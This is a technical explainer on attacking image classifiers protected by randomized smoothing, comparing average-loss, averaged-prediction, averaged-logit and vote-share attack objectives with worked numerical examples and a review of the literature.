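# Attacking classifiers smoothed with random noise: why averaging softmax losses or outputs can fail, and what attack comparisons show

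## Smoothed classifiers and what counts as fooling them

Randomised smoothing makes an ordinary classifier resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. The system adds random noise to an image many times, runs every noisy copy through a neural network, and returns the class the network picks most often. A change to the image provably cannot alter the winning class if it stays within a certain distance, which depends on how lopsided the vote is. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version of this guarantee that most later work uses, which is tighter than earlier ones.

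To fool a smoothed classifier, an attacker must change the outcome of a vote. Votes are hard to optimise directly, so researchers have used several similar-looking objectives instead, and some work better than others. Explaining why requires some terms from ordinary classifiers.

### Scores, losses and perturbations

A neural network classifier computes a real number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive outputs that sum to one by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become outputs of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest output.

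Cross-entropy loss, also called softmax loss, is minus the logarithm of the softmax output for the correct class. If the first class in the example is correct, the loss is about 0.41. The loss falls towards zero as the output for the correct class approaches one, and grows without limit as that output approaches zero. An output of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, and an output of 0.0001 gives 9.2. Training lowers this loss, and most attacks are designed to raise it.

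An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an image that makes the classifier answer wrongly but is too small for a person to notice. The main measure of its size for the attacks in this report is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Cohen and colleagues note that when pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of norm 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, a hundred pixels by 25 levels each, or a thousand by 8.

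Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for such a perturbation. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a step along it. If the new δ is longer than the permitted radius r, the attacker shrinks it back to length r, and then repeats. In the ℓ2 version the attacker usually normalises the gradient before stepping:

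δ ← project(δ + η · gradient / ‖gradient‖)

Every step then has length η before projection, and the gradient determines only its direction. Cohen and colleagues used 20 steps of length 0.1, so their perturbations could travel at most 2.0 in total.

### From one network to a vote

Call the ordinary network the base classifier. Write f(x) for the class it returns on input x, and F(x) for its full list of softmax outputs. Let ε be a noise draw: a random vector whose every coordinate comes independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is then

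g(x) = argmax over classes c of P(f(x + ε) = c)

The probability on the right is the vote share of class c, and g returns the class with the largest share. Each noise draw counts as one full vote, however confident the base classifier is.

A second construction keeps the degrees of confidence. It averages the softmax outputs themselves:

G(x) = E[F(x + ε)]

The smoothed hard classifier g returns the class that wins the most votes across noise draws, while the smoothed soft classifier G averages the outputs. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) use these names in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Suppose that on three noise draws of a cat picture, with dog as the only other class, the output for "cat" is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The cat wins two of three votes, a share of 0.67, while its averaged prediction is 0.60. The two numbers often move together,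 but they need not agree.

G matters to an attacker because it has a usable gradient. With a fixed set of noise draws, a tiny change to the image usually flips no votes, so g's vote count is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few places. Salman and colleagues describe the direct search for adversarial examples of g as "somewhat ill-behaved" for this reason, and attack G instead. However, g is normally the classifier that is certified and deployed.

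Notation can confuse readers who move between papers. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) uses one formula for the smoothed classifier but varies the function applied to the logits. The formula gives the averaged prediction when that function is softmax, and the vote shares when it is "hardmax", which puts a one on the largest logit and zeros elsewhere.

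Smoothing lowers accuracy on unattacked images. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against, and a network trained only on clean images may classify noisy ones badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Even so, the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unattacked ImageNet photographs was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.50 and 44% at σ = 1.00.

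### The certified radius

Suppose the winning class at x has vote share pA and the runner-up has share pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class at x + δ for every perturbation with ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the difference in the brackets is about 2.56, and multiplying it by σ/2 = 0.125 gives R of about 0.32. This radius covers a change of about 80 brightness levels in one pixel, or 25 levels in each of ten pixels.

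The formula follows from a proof by Salman and colleagues that, whatever the network, Φ⁻¹ of a vote share cannot change by more than 1/σ per unit of distance. At σ = 0.25 that limit is 4. In the example, the winner's value starts at 1.28 and the runner-up's at −1.28. Since the first can fall and the second can rise by at most 4 per unit, the gap of 2.56 closes by at most 8 per unit, and the two values cannot meet before distance 0.32.

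Cohen and colleagues' proof shows which base classifier reaches this limit. In the two-class case, it has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation δ. Of all base classifiers that give the winner a share of pA at x, this one gives that class the smallest share at x + δ. That share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the example, it is 0.74 at norm 0.16, 0.5 at 0.32, and 0.24 at 0.50.

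The bound is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares at x would change its smoothed answer. The method is also attractive because it needs only the vote shares, so the certificate applies to any network without modification. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, a November 2026 paper, still uses this black-box property.

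But the network under attack need not be the worst case. Its boundary may curve or face another direction, so the nearest adversarial example may be well beyond R. (For a linear base classifier with two classes, there is always one just beyond R, because smoothing leaves the boundary unchanged and R equals the exact distance to it.) Knowing more about the network can enlarge the certificate. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites earlier work that obtained larger radii from first-order or second-order information.

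Delattre and colleagues attribute part of the gap to smoothness. They estimated how steeply a 110-layer network's outputs can change near an input, getting 235 for a network trained without noise and 19 for one trained at σ = 0.50. Networks with gentler slopes cannot behave like the worst case, in which the output switches abruptly at the boundary. This explanation fits the averaged prediction better than the vote, because a hard vote switches abruptly at a boundary however gentle the network's slope is. The slope estimates come from a search that may miss the steepest point, so they help explain the gap but do not certify a larger radius.

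A failed attack is therefore hard to interpret. When Cohen and colleagues searched as far as 1.5R, they found no adversarial example for most images, which could mean that the network was robust there or that the search was poor. The usual summary figures also leave true robust accuracy uncertain, because they only bound it. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius, is a lower bound, up to a small statistical error. Empirical robust accuracy, the share still classified correctly after a particular attack, is an upper bound, which a better attack would lower.

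A certificate also doesn't show whether the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that it bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, and that the starting answer may be wrong or the result of an attack. They imagine a random classifier that favours one class with probability 0.75 on every input. At σ = 0.25, the two-class formula would give every picture a certified radius of about 0.17, including those the classifier gets wrong.

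### The condition for success

For an image x with correct class c, an attack on g succeeds when it finds a δ within the permitted radius and some wrong class b such that

P(f(x + δ + ε) = b) ≥ P(f(x + δ + ε) = c)

For an attack to succeed, some wrong class must have at least the vote share of the correct class. The inequality includes ties because Cohen and colleagues leave g undefined there, but an attacker who wants a definite error needs the wrong class strictly ahead. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) instead requires a nearby point where g gives a different answer than at x. Apart from ties, the two definitions agree whenever g classifies x correctly.

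With two classes, an attack succeeds when it pushes the correct class's share of the votes below one half. With more classes there is no fixed threshold, and the size of the fall in that share can be misleading. An attack that lowers the share from 0.90 to 0.40 still fails if the remaining votes split 0.35 and 0.25 between two wrong classes. Another attack might lower it only from 0.34 to 0.32 but succeed because one wrong class rises from 0.31 to 0.33. The condition for success also ignores how confident the network was on any single noise draw. An attack therefore gains no votes by making the network more confidently wrong on copies it already misclassified, which matters for the competing attack objectives.

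The number of classes affects the certificate too. With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.6, a runner-up probability pB of 0.1 gives a radius of 0.19. If all the remaining votes are assumed to go to one other class, pB is 0.4 and the radius shrinks to 0.06. The standard certification procedure makes this assumption because it then has only one share to estimate.

### Estimating the vote, and declining to answer

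Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so the deployed system estimates them by sampling, which makes its answers partly random.

Cohen and colleagues gave two procedures. PREDICT runs n noisy copies of the input through the base classifier, counts the votes and tests whether the leading class's margin over the runner-up could plausibly be chance. It returns the leading class if the margin passes the test and abstains otherwise. The probability that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) is at most α, which the user sets, commonly to 0.001. The test requires a larger share of the votes when n is small. With α at 0.001 and 100 votes divided between two classes, PREDICT returns the leading class at 67–33 but abstains at 66–34. With 10,000 votes, a lead of roughly 5,165 to 4,835 is enough.

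The other procedure, CERTIFY, uses a small first sample, typically 100 draws, to guess the winner. It then takes a fresh sample, typically 100,000 draws, to find a lower confidence bound on the winner's share. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY uses it in place of pA in the radius formula; otherwise, it abstains. On ImageNet, certifying one image took 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 draws. Researchers are still trying to shorten this time. *RRISE* (2026), for example, trains a second network to predict the vote distribution directly.

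The ideal g is deterministic, but near its decision boundary the sampled version may give different answers for the same input. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) therefore defines adversarial examples with a confidence level. A point is adversarial at level 0.8 if the sampled classifier departs from the original answer on at least 80% of calls. For a two-class system that takes a majority vote over 100 draws, the wrong class then needs a true probability of about 0.55, slightly more than the 0.5 that suffices in theory.

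An attacker can also make the system abstain, even within the certified radius, by pushing the vote close to even without changing the winner. In the earlier example with R = 0.32 and the worst-case base classifier, a perturbation of norm 0.30 leaves the correct class with a share of 0.53. The certificate holds because g has not changed its answer, but a system that uses 100 draws will abstain more than 99% of the time. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and suggested certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a margin. On unattacked ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained 12% of the time with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

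The harm from a forced abstention depends on how the system handles it. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) point out in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that an abstention hands the case to a fallback, perhaps a human operator, so an attacker who constantly triggers abstentions can make the system useless without causing a single wrong label. They studied other kinds of certifier and attacks during training, but the point applies here too.

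Researchers also score abstentions in opposite ways. Salman and colleagues count an attacked image as correct only if the system gives the right answer, so an abstention counts as a success for the attacker. *Robust Privacy* (2026) studies attempts to extract information from a smoothed model, where an abstention gives the attacker nothing, so for those experiments it makes the model return a label every time. Under the first convention, measured robustness depends on the number of noise draws as well as on the network. Salman and colleagues found that accuracy under their attack rose as PREDICT used more draws, because it abstained less often.

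## Averaging losses, averaging outputs and counting votes: the competing attack objectives

An attacker who knows the base classifier's weights can compute its outputs and gradients on as many noisy copies of an image as time allows. Gradient ascent increases a single number, so the attacker has to combine the results from these copies into one. Researchers have averaged the losses, the softmax outputs and the logits, and have also tried to optimize the vote counts directly. These choices give different attacks, although papers often describe them in the same words.

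### Five ways to combine noise draws

In the formulas below, c is the correct class, F_c is the softmax output for that class, z is the list of logits, f is the base classifier's predicted class, and E is the mean over noise draws. The attacker chooses δ within the permitted radius and evaluates everything at the perturbed, noisy image x + δ + ε. The last column uses the cat picture from the previous section, with outputs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for "cat" on three noise draws and dog as the only other class.

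| Objective | Formula | Value for the cat picture |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | maximise E[−log F_c] | 0.61 |
| Loss of the averaged prediction | maximise −log E[F_c] | 0.51 |
| Expected output | minimise E[F_c] | 0.60 |
| Loss of the averaged logits | maximise −log softmax(E[z])_c | 0.44 |
| Vote share | minimise P(f = c) | 0.67 |

The average-loss attack takes the negative logarithm of the output on each draw, which gives losses of 0.11, 0.51 and 1.20, and then averages them to get 0.61. The averaged-prediction attack, which Salman and colleagues named SmoothAdv, averages the outputs to get 0.60 and then takes the negative logarithm, which gives 0.51. The expected-output objective uses the average output of 0.60 without taking a logarithm.

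When the logits are averaged, only the difference between the two classes' logits matters. This difference is 2.20, 0.41 and −0.85 on the three draws, with a mean of 0.59. Softmax turns the mean into an output of 0.64, which gives a loss of 0.44.

With a single noise draw, the first, second and fourth rows of the table all reduce to the ordinary softmax loss. With several draws, the average loss is at least as large as the loss of the averaged prediction, by Jensen's inequality. The two are equal only if the correct class gets the same output on every draw.

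Cohen and colleagues used the inequality to justify training their base classifiers on noisy images. This training lowers the average loss, which is an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. The bound doesn't help an attacker, who wants to raise the loss of the averaged prediction, because the average loss can rise while the averaged prediction hardly changes.

### Why the outer logarithm does not matter

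Suppose one perturbation lowers the averaged output for "cat" to 0.45 and another lowers it to 0.55. The corresponding losses are 0.80 and 0.60. A lower averaged output always gives a higher loss, because −log falls steadily as its argument rises, so the same δ minimises E[F_c] and maximises −log E[F_c]. Salman and colleagues make the same observation about their own objective.

The gradients agree too, up to their length:

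∇(−log E[F_c]) = −∇E[F_c] / E[F_c]

The denominator is a single positive number, so it cannot change the gradient's direction, which is all that the version of PGD described earlier uses. Given the same starting point, step size and noise draws, the two attacks therefore produce the same sequence of perturbations. If the attacker used the raw gradient, the step lengths would differ, but the two attacks would still have the same optimum. When the logarithm is inside the average, each noise draw has its own denominator, so the directions can differ.

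An attacker can also pick a wrong class t and maximise E[F_t]. By the same argument, this has the same optimum as minimising −log E[F_t], so it is the targeted version of the averaged-prediction attack. With two classes, the targeted and untargeted versions are the same, because F_t = 1 − F_c.

With three or more classes, targeted and untargeted attacks can select different perturbations. Suppose one perturbation gives averaged outputs of 0.36 for the correct class and 0.32 for each of two wrong ones, while another gives 0.45 for the correct class, 0.50 for the first wrong class and 0.05 for the second. The untargeted attack selects the first perturbation, which leaves the correct class in the lead. An attack targeting the first wrong class selects the second perturbation, which changes the winner. The attacker does not know in advance which target is easiest, and trying them all takes 9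 runs per image on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and 999 on ImageNet.

### Working on the votes themselves

The vote-share objective is closest to the attacker's goal, and with two classes it matches that goal exactly. The true vote share has a gradient because averaging over the whole normal distribution smooths out the jumps between votes. But a count over a finite sample keeps those jumps, so it gives the attacker no usable gradient.

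Salman and colleagues point to a way around this, a result known as Stein's lemma:

∇P(f(x + δ + ε) = c) = E[(ε/σ²) · 1(f(x + δ + ε) = c)]

The last factor is one when the base classifier predicts c and zero otherwise. The attacker averages the noise vectors that leave the prediction correct and moves the image in the opposite direction. This requires only the predicted labels, not the network's gradient. The formula also holds with softmax outputs in place of votes. But Salman and colleagues found attacks based on this kind of estimate "quite weak" and suspected that the estimate varied too much from sample to sample.

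Their main attack uses softmax outputs and ordinary gradients instead. An appendix to their paper derives it from the correct class's vote share. Replacing each vote with the softmax output for that class gives the expected-output objective, which the attack minimises, and adding the logarithm gives SmoothAdv. Methods for training smoothed classifiers commonly make the same replacement, as Jeong and Shin note in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020). The replacement is an approximation, because a vote doesn't reflect how confident the classifier is.

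### How the average loss became an attack on smoothing

Averaging over randomness in an attack comes from work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted to make an object that a classifier would get wrong from any angle. They introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker samples random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise at each step and optimises the average result. Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle with a pattern designed to make the classifier label it a rifle. The classifier labelled 82 of 100 photographs as a rifle, 16 as another wrong class and 2 as a turtle.

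Their objective was the mean of log F_t over random transformations, where t was the target class, minus a penalty for visible changes in colour. Because the logarithm was inside the average, they were optimising an average loss. But they measured success by counting votes, using the share of transformed images that the classifier assigned to the target. This share averaged 96.4% over 1,000 flat images under random rotation, rescaling, noise and other changes.

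That success does not carry over to the attack Cohen and colleagues later used, because the turtle attack was targeted and theirs was untargeted. A targeted attacker lowers the average loss for class t. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the averaged output is no higher than this average, which helps the attacker just as it helps in training. If the average loss for t falls below 0.69, the averaged output for t must be above one half, and t wins the averaged prediction. An untargeted attacker raises the average loss for the correct class, and no finite value of that loss guarantees that the averaged prediction will change.

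EOT soon became a standard tool for testing defences that use randomness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine recently published defences and found that seven seemed strong only because they deprived attackers of useful gradients. They used EOT against those that did this by randomly changing the input. Their formula for EOT is the expectation of f(t(x)), where t is now a random transformation. They had defined f as the network's class probabilities, so the formula literally describes an expected output. It does not specify whether the loss is taken before or after averaging, although their general description of attacks includes maximising a classification loss.

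Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) later advised evaluators, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, to "properly ensemble over randomness" by repeating each attack step with several random choices. They mentioned that both the classifier's output and the gradient of the loss become random, but they too did not specify which to average. They described the aim as finding examples that are consistently adversarial across random choices. This is natural against a defence that classifies just one random copy of the input, because each additional random choice that causes an error improves the attacker's chances.

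Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, applied the idea to a classifier that adds normal noise and counts votes. They averaged the gradient of the loss over noise draws, citing both of these works, to make sure that randomness alone was not defeating the attack. They also pointed out that the distribution of votes is different from the softmax distribution, yet their attack used the softmax loss. When they found a gap between certified and measured accuracy, they allowed that stronger attacks might one day close part of it. (These details come from the final version of the paper, which also discusses Cohen and colleagues' results. Salman and colleagues cite it under an earlier title, *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness*.)

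Cohen and colleagues say they followed Li and colleagues. At each step they drew 1,000 noise vectors, computed the gradient of the softmax loss for each noisy copy, added the gradients and normalised the sum. Adding and averaging give the same direction, so this is the average-loss attack. Their notation is easy to misread because f stands for the predicted class in most of the paper but for the vector of class scores in the formula for this attack.

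Directly after describing the attack, they wrote that its objective is "not actually the attack objective of interest" and then stated the vote-share condition given in the previous section. They added that effective attacks on randomised smoothing were outside the scope of their paper. The paper that made the average-loss objective well known therefore also contains the first criticism of it in this setting.

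### "Wrong" and "right" objectives

Salman and colleagues sharpened the criticism later in 2019. They wrote the two formulas one after the other, gave the solution of the average-loss version the subscript "wrong", and warned readers not to confuse it with their own. They attribute the average-loss version to section G.3 of Cohen and colleagues' paper, but in the final version of that paper the attack is in section J.3, and appendix G is about image resolution.

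In their reading, the two formulas describe different tasks. Maximising the average loss looks for an adversarial example of the base classifier that still works under added noise. Maximising the loss of the averaged prediction attacks the smoothed classifier itself by lowering the probability it assigns to the correct answer. They also cite Cohen and colleagues' weak attack results as evidence that the difference matters in practice.

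The first task is harder than necessary. A perturbation that fooled the base classifier on nearly every noisy copy would win the vote, but an attacker only needs to fool it on enough copies for one wrong class to tie with the correct one. Salman and colleagues' distinction is therefore sound. Their use of "right" is narrower than it may seem, though, because it refers to attacks on G, the classifier that averages softmax outputs. SmoothAdv is still an approximation when used against g, which counts votes.

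### Averaged logits and the defence's own rule

The averaged-logit objective has a separate origin, in attacks on several networks at once. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, wanted perturbations that would fool a network they had no access to, so they optimised each one against a group of networks they did have. They compared averaging the networks' logits, their predicted probabilities and their losses. Averaging over noisy copies of the input to one network, instead of over several networks, gives the averaged-logit, averaged-prediction and average-loss attacks.

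Averaging the logits worked best for them across various attack methods and groups of networks. They argued that logits keep fine detail about the relations between class probabilities. But this is weak evidence about smoothing, because their networks had different weights and they counted an attack as successful if it fooled other networks. An attacker of a smoothed classifier has a single network and needs to change its vote.

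The attack objective that fits best depends partly on how the defence reaches its decision. The defence in *Stochastic Security* (2020) averages logits over random transformations of the input and returns the class with the largest average, so the averaged-logit attack works directly on the deployed classifier. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, studied a defence that applies random image transformations and averages the softmax outputs. They chose averaging over a majority vote because it performed better in their experiments, and the averaged-prediction attack matches that decision rule. The smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues counts votes, so the differentiable objectives are all substitutes for the real one.

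### One name for several attacks

The early papers did not settle whether the loss goes inside or outside the average, so "EOT" has come to cover more than one objective. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, for example, the formulas average the logarithm of the target's probability, but a sentence between two of them refers to the expected probability, with no logarithm.

Later descriptions differ in the same way. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes an EOT attack that averages the gradients of the loss over randomly transformed copies of the input, which is the average-loss version. In *RAIN* (2020), which proposes a defence based on random transformations, the EOT attack follows the gradient of the expected prediction. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes EOT as sending the same input to the defended model several times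 and averaging the outputs. Its attacker sees only the model's scores and uses no gradients. Readers told that a defence survived "an EOT attack" therefore can't tell which objective was used unless the evaluators also give the formula or the code.

Accounts of the 2019 dispute can be imprecise in the same way. It is wrong to say that Cohen and colleagues maximised the "expected softmax output". They maximised the expected softmax loss, which Salman and colleagues criticised. Minimising the expected softmax output for the correct class would give the same optimum as SmoothAdv, the attack that Salman and colleagues recommended.

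## How an attack can raise the average loss without changing the prediction

Cohen and colleagues' attack searches for the perturbation with the highest average loss for the correct class. That perturbation may leave the smoothed classifier's prediction unchanged even when another perturbation within the same radius would change it. An invented example with two classes and ten noise draws shows how this can happen.

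We can compare two perturbations, P and Q, of the earlier cat picture, with dog as the only other class. Under P, the base classifier has low confidence on every noisy copy. Under Q, it has high confidence on every copy but misclassifies two of them.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Output for "cat" | 0.4 on six draws, 0.6 on four | 0.0001 on two draws, 0.99 on eight |
| Average loss | 0.75 | 1.85 |
| Averaged prediction for "cat" | 0.48 | 0.79 |
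| Loss of the averaged prediction | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Votes for "dog" | 6 | 2 |

P fools the smoothed classifier, because "dog" wins by six votes to four. Q leaves the prediction unchanged, with "cat" still winning by eight to two, but its average loss is more than twice P's. The average-loss attack therefore selects Q, while the averaged-prediction attack selects P.

A draw is lost when the base classifier no longer predicts the correct class on it. Q's two lost draws each have a loss of 9.21, and the other eight each have 0.01. If the attacker lowers the output on one lost draw from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the average loss rises by 0.46, although no vote changes and the averaged prediction falls by only 0.00001. If the attacker instead lowers the output on a correct draw from 0.99 to 0.4, "dog" gains a vote and the averaged prediction falls by 0.06, but the average loss rises by only 0.09, about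 a fifth as much as in the first case.

The two attacks in effect lower different means of the outputs. The average loss is minus the logarithm of the geometric mean, and that mean is 0.47 for P and 0.16 for Q. A single output close to zero can pull the geometric mean close to zero. The averaged prediction is the arithmetic mean, which one draw in ten can lower by at most 0.1.

The bound that Salman and colleagues proved on how fast vote shares can change allows one network to behave in both ways this close to the same image. If the true vote shares were 0.4 and 0.8, as in the example, P and Q would have to be at least 1.09σ apart, which is 0.27 at σ = 0.25. Both points can fit within an attack radius of 0.5. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained networks give an attacker this choice.

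### Which noise draws steer the attack

Gradient attacks take small steps rather than comparing finished perturbations, and each noise draw contributes to the direction of each step. We can use the chain rule to work out how much each draw contributes, though neither Cohen and colleagues nor Salman and colleagues do this.

Let s be the softmax output for the correct class on one draw, and let u = log(s / (1 − s)) be the log-odds of that class. With two classes, u is the difference between the two logits. With more classes the formulas below still hold, and 1 − s is the total output of all the wrong classes. For a single draw,

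∇(−log s) = −(1 − s) · ∇u

∇(−s) = −s(1 − s) · ∇u

The average-loss attack follows the mean of the first expression over all draws, and the averaged-prediction attack follows the mean of the second, which its outer logarithm only rescales. Both attacks therefore sum the same directions, those that reduce the log-odds of the correct class fastest on each draw, but weight them differently.

| Output s for the correct class | Weight in the average-loss attack, 1 − s | Weight in the averaged-prediction attack, s(1 − s) |
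|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The average-loss attack gives a noise draw more weight the worse it is for the correct class, so draws that are already misclassified have the most influence. The averaged-prediction attack gives the most weight to undecided draws, where the output for the correct class is about one half, and the weight falls towards zero as that output approaches zero or one.

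At Q, the two lost draws carry 96% of the total weight in the average-loss attack and 0.25% in the averaged-prediction attack. An attacker using the average loss therefore keeps pushing almost entirely on two votes the attacker has already won, while one using the averaged prediction pushes mostly on the other eight. The averaged-prediction attack then does almost nothing to keep the lost draws where they are, but their weight recovers if their outputs move back towards one half.

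The attack's direction depends on each draw's gradient as well as its weight. A draw has more influence if its log-odds change steeply with the image, and draws whose gradients point the same way reinforce each other. If raising the loss on draws that are already misclassified also pushes the others toward misclassification, the average-loss attack can succeed despite its weights.

### When the two objectives agree

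With a single noise draw, the two attacks are identical because there is nothing to average. Salman and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks on adversarial examples found with one noise draw per image, so an average-loss attack would have produced the same examples. The robustness those networks gained, one of the paper's main results, is therefore evidence for attacking noisy images during training, but not for choosing one objective over the other. On CIFAR-10 they trained with up to eight draws and found that more draws tended to give higher certified accuracy, but they did not train a matching set of networks with the average loss.

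The attacks also agree when the base classifier is linear with two classes, so comparing them on such a model would show no difference. The log-odds have the same gradient on every draw, so the weights on the draws change only the length of the summed gradient, and both attacks move the input straight toward the decision boundary. A perturbation shifts the log-odds of all the draws by the same amount, so it cannot make some draws much worse while leaving others confidently correct, as Q does.

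For an ordinary network, the two attacks are nearly the same when every draw is confidently correct, because s(1 − s) is close to 1 − s when s is close to one. Their objectives are also close. For example, if two draws have outputs of 0.99 and 0.97, the average loss and the loss of the averaged prediction are both 0.020. As long as every output is at least one half, the relative weights that the two attacks give to any pair of draws differ by at most a factor of two, compared with a factor of 9,900 at Q.

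So the two attacks differ once the base classifier misclassifies some noisy copies, and on many images it does so from the start. A vote share of 0.9 on the unattacked image means the base classifier gets one noisy copy in ten wrong. Suppose it gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 on those copies and 0.95 on the rest. Before the attacker's first step, the misclassified copies already have 67% of the weight in the average-loss attack and 17% in the averaged-prediction attack.

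### The same problem with many images or many pixels

Researchers have also encountered this problem in other attacks that use one perturbation to change many predictions. A universal perturbation is a single change added to many images to make a network misclassify most of them. The usual objective is the loss averaged over images, which has the same form as the loss averaged over noise draws.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, describe the images as competing because each pulls the perturbation in a different direction. Since cross-entropy has no upper limit, they see a "winner-takes-all tendency" in untargeted attacks, where the perturbation makes the network confidently wrong on some images and leaves it right on others. They point out that this can give a higher average loss than misclassifying more images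 with less confidence, which is the choice between Q and P.

Their remedy is to cap the loss on each image at −log 0.2, or about 1.61, so that the attacker gains nothing by pushing an output below 0.2. They did not apply the cap to smoothing, but in the example above it would make the attacker prefer P to Q, because Q's average loss would fall from 1.85 to 0.33 while P's would stay at 0.75. Any cap below about 3.7 would have the same effect.

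With two classes, a capped average loss above 1.15 also guarantees an untargeted attacker that more than half of the draws are lost, which the plain average loss cannot do. A lost draw contributes at most 1.61 to the capped average and a correct draw at most log 2, or 0.69, and 1.15 is halfway between these values. P shows that an attack can succeed well below this threshold.

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) proposed the same kind of cap for the same reason in *Universal Adversarial Training*, noting that a single image could drive the average loss to infinity. They built universal perturbations against Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, from five random subsets of the training images and tested them on the whole validation set. The attack was more successful with a cap of 9 than without one.

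A cap of 9 is loose, since it matters only when the output for the correct class falls below about 0.0001, and it would leave Q ahead of P. The cap still helped, which suggests that extreme losses on some images were distorting the uncapped attack. This is direct evidence that averaging an unbounded loss can waste an attacker's effort, but it doesn't show how much is wasted in attacks on smoothed classifiers. Inception-V3 had no defence, and different photographs probably favour perturbations in more varied directions than noisy copies of one photograph do. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) still uses the cap in its cross-entropy attacks.

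Attacks on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, also average a loss, but over pixels instead of noise draws. *SegPGD* (2022) splits this average into separate terms for correctly classified and misclassified pixels. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) attributes the poor performance of cross-entropy attacks to the loss's gradient, which grows as the output for the correct class approaches zero, so the most badly misclassified pixels have the most influence. One of its remedies is to leave misclassified pixels out of the loss. Another is to replace cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which doesn't require leaving those pixels out.

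*TsallisPGD* (2026) makes the same diagnosis and proposes a bounded loss whose gradient peak the attacker can move. A simple family of losses with this property, (1 − sᵃ)/a, links the two smoothing attacks. The attacker chooses a > 0. As a approaches zero, the loss becomes −log s, the softmax loss. When a is 1, it is 1 − s, and its average over noise draws has the same optimum as the averaged-prediction attack. The weight on each draw's log-odds gradient is sᵃ(1 − s), which peaks at s = a/(1 + a). Moving from the average-loss attack to the averaged-prediction attack therefore shifts the peak from an output of zero to an output of one half.

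### Why the bound helps a defender but not an attacker

By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction:

E[−log s] ≥ −log E[s]

This holds because −log curves upwards. If m is the mean output, the tangent to −log at m never rises above the curve, so −log s is at least −log m − (s − m)/m on every draw. The last term averages to zero because s − m does, so the average of −log s is at least −log m.

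The gap between the two sides is 0.02 for P and 1.62 for Q, where it makes up 87% of the average loss. An attacker who maximises the average loss can raise it by making the outputs more uneven, which widens the gap without making the averaged prediction any worse.

This problem does not affect a defender who minimises the average loss, as Cohen and colleagues did when training on noisy images. If training brings the average loss on an image down to 0.10, the average predicted probability of the correct class must be at least 0.90.

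A high average loss does not imply that the prediction has changed. Suppose that one noise draw in ten gives the correct class an output of e^(−10L), where L can be as large as we like, and the other nine give it almost 1. The average loss is then at least L, but the correct class still gets nine votes in ten and an average output of about 0.9.

If the correct class leads the averaged prediction among K classes, its averaged probability is at least 1/K, so the loss of the averaged prediction is at most log K. That is 0.69 for two classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand. A loss above this threshold proves that the averaged prediction has changed.

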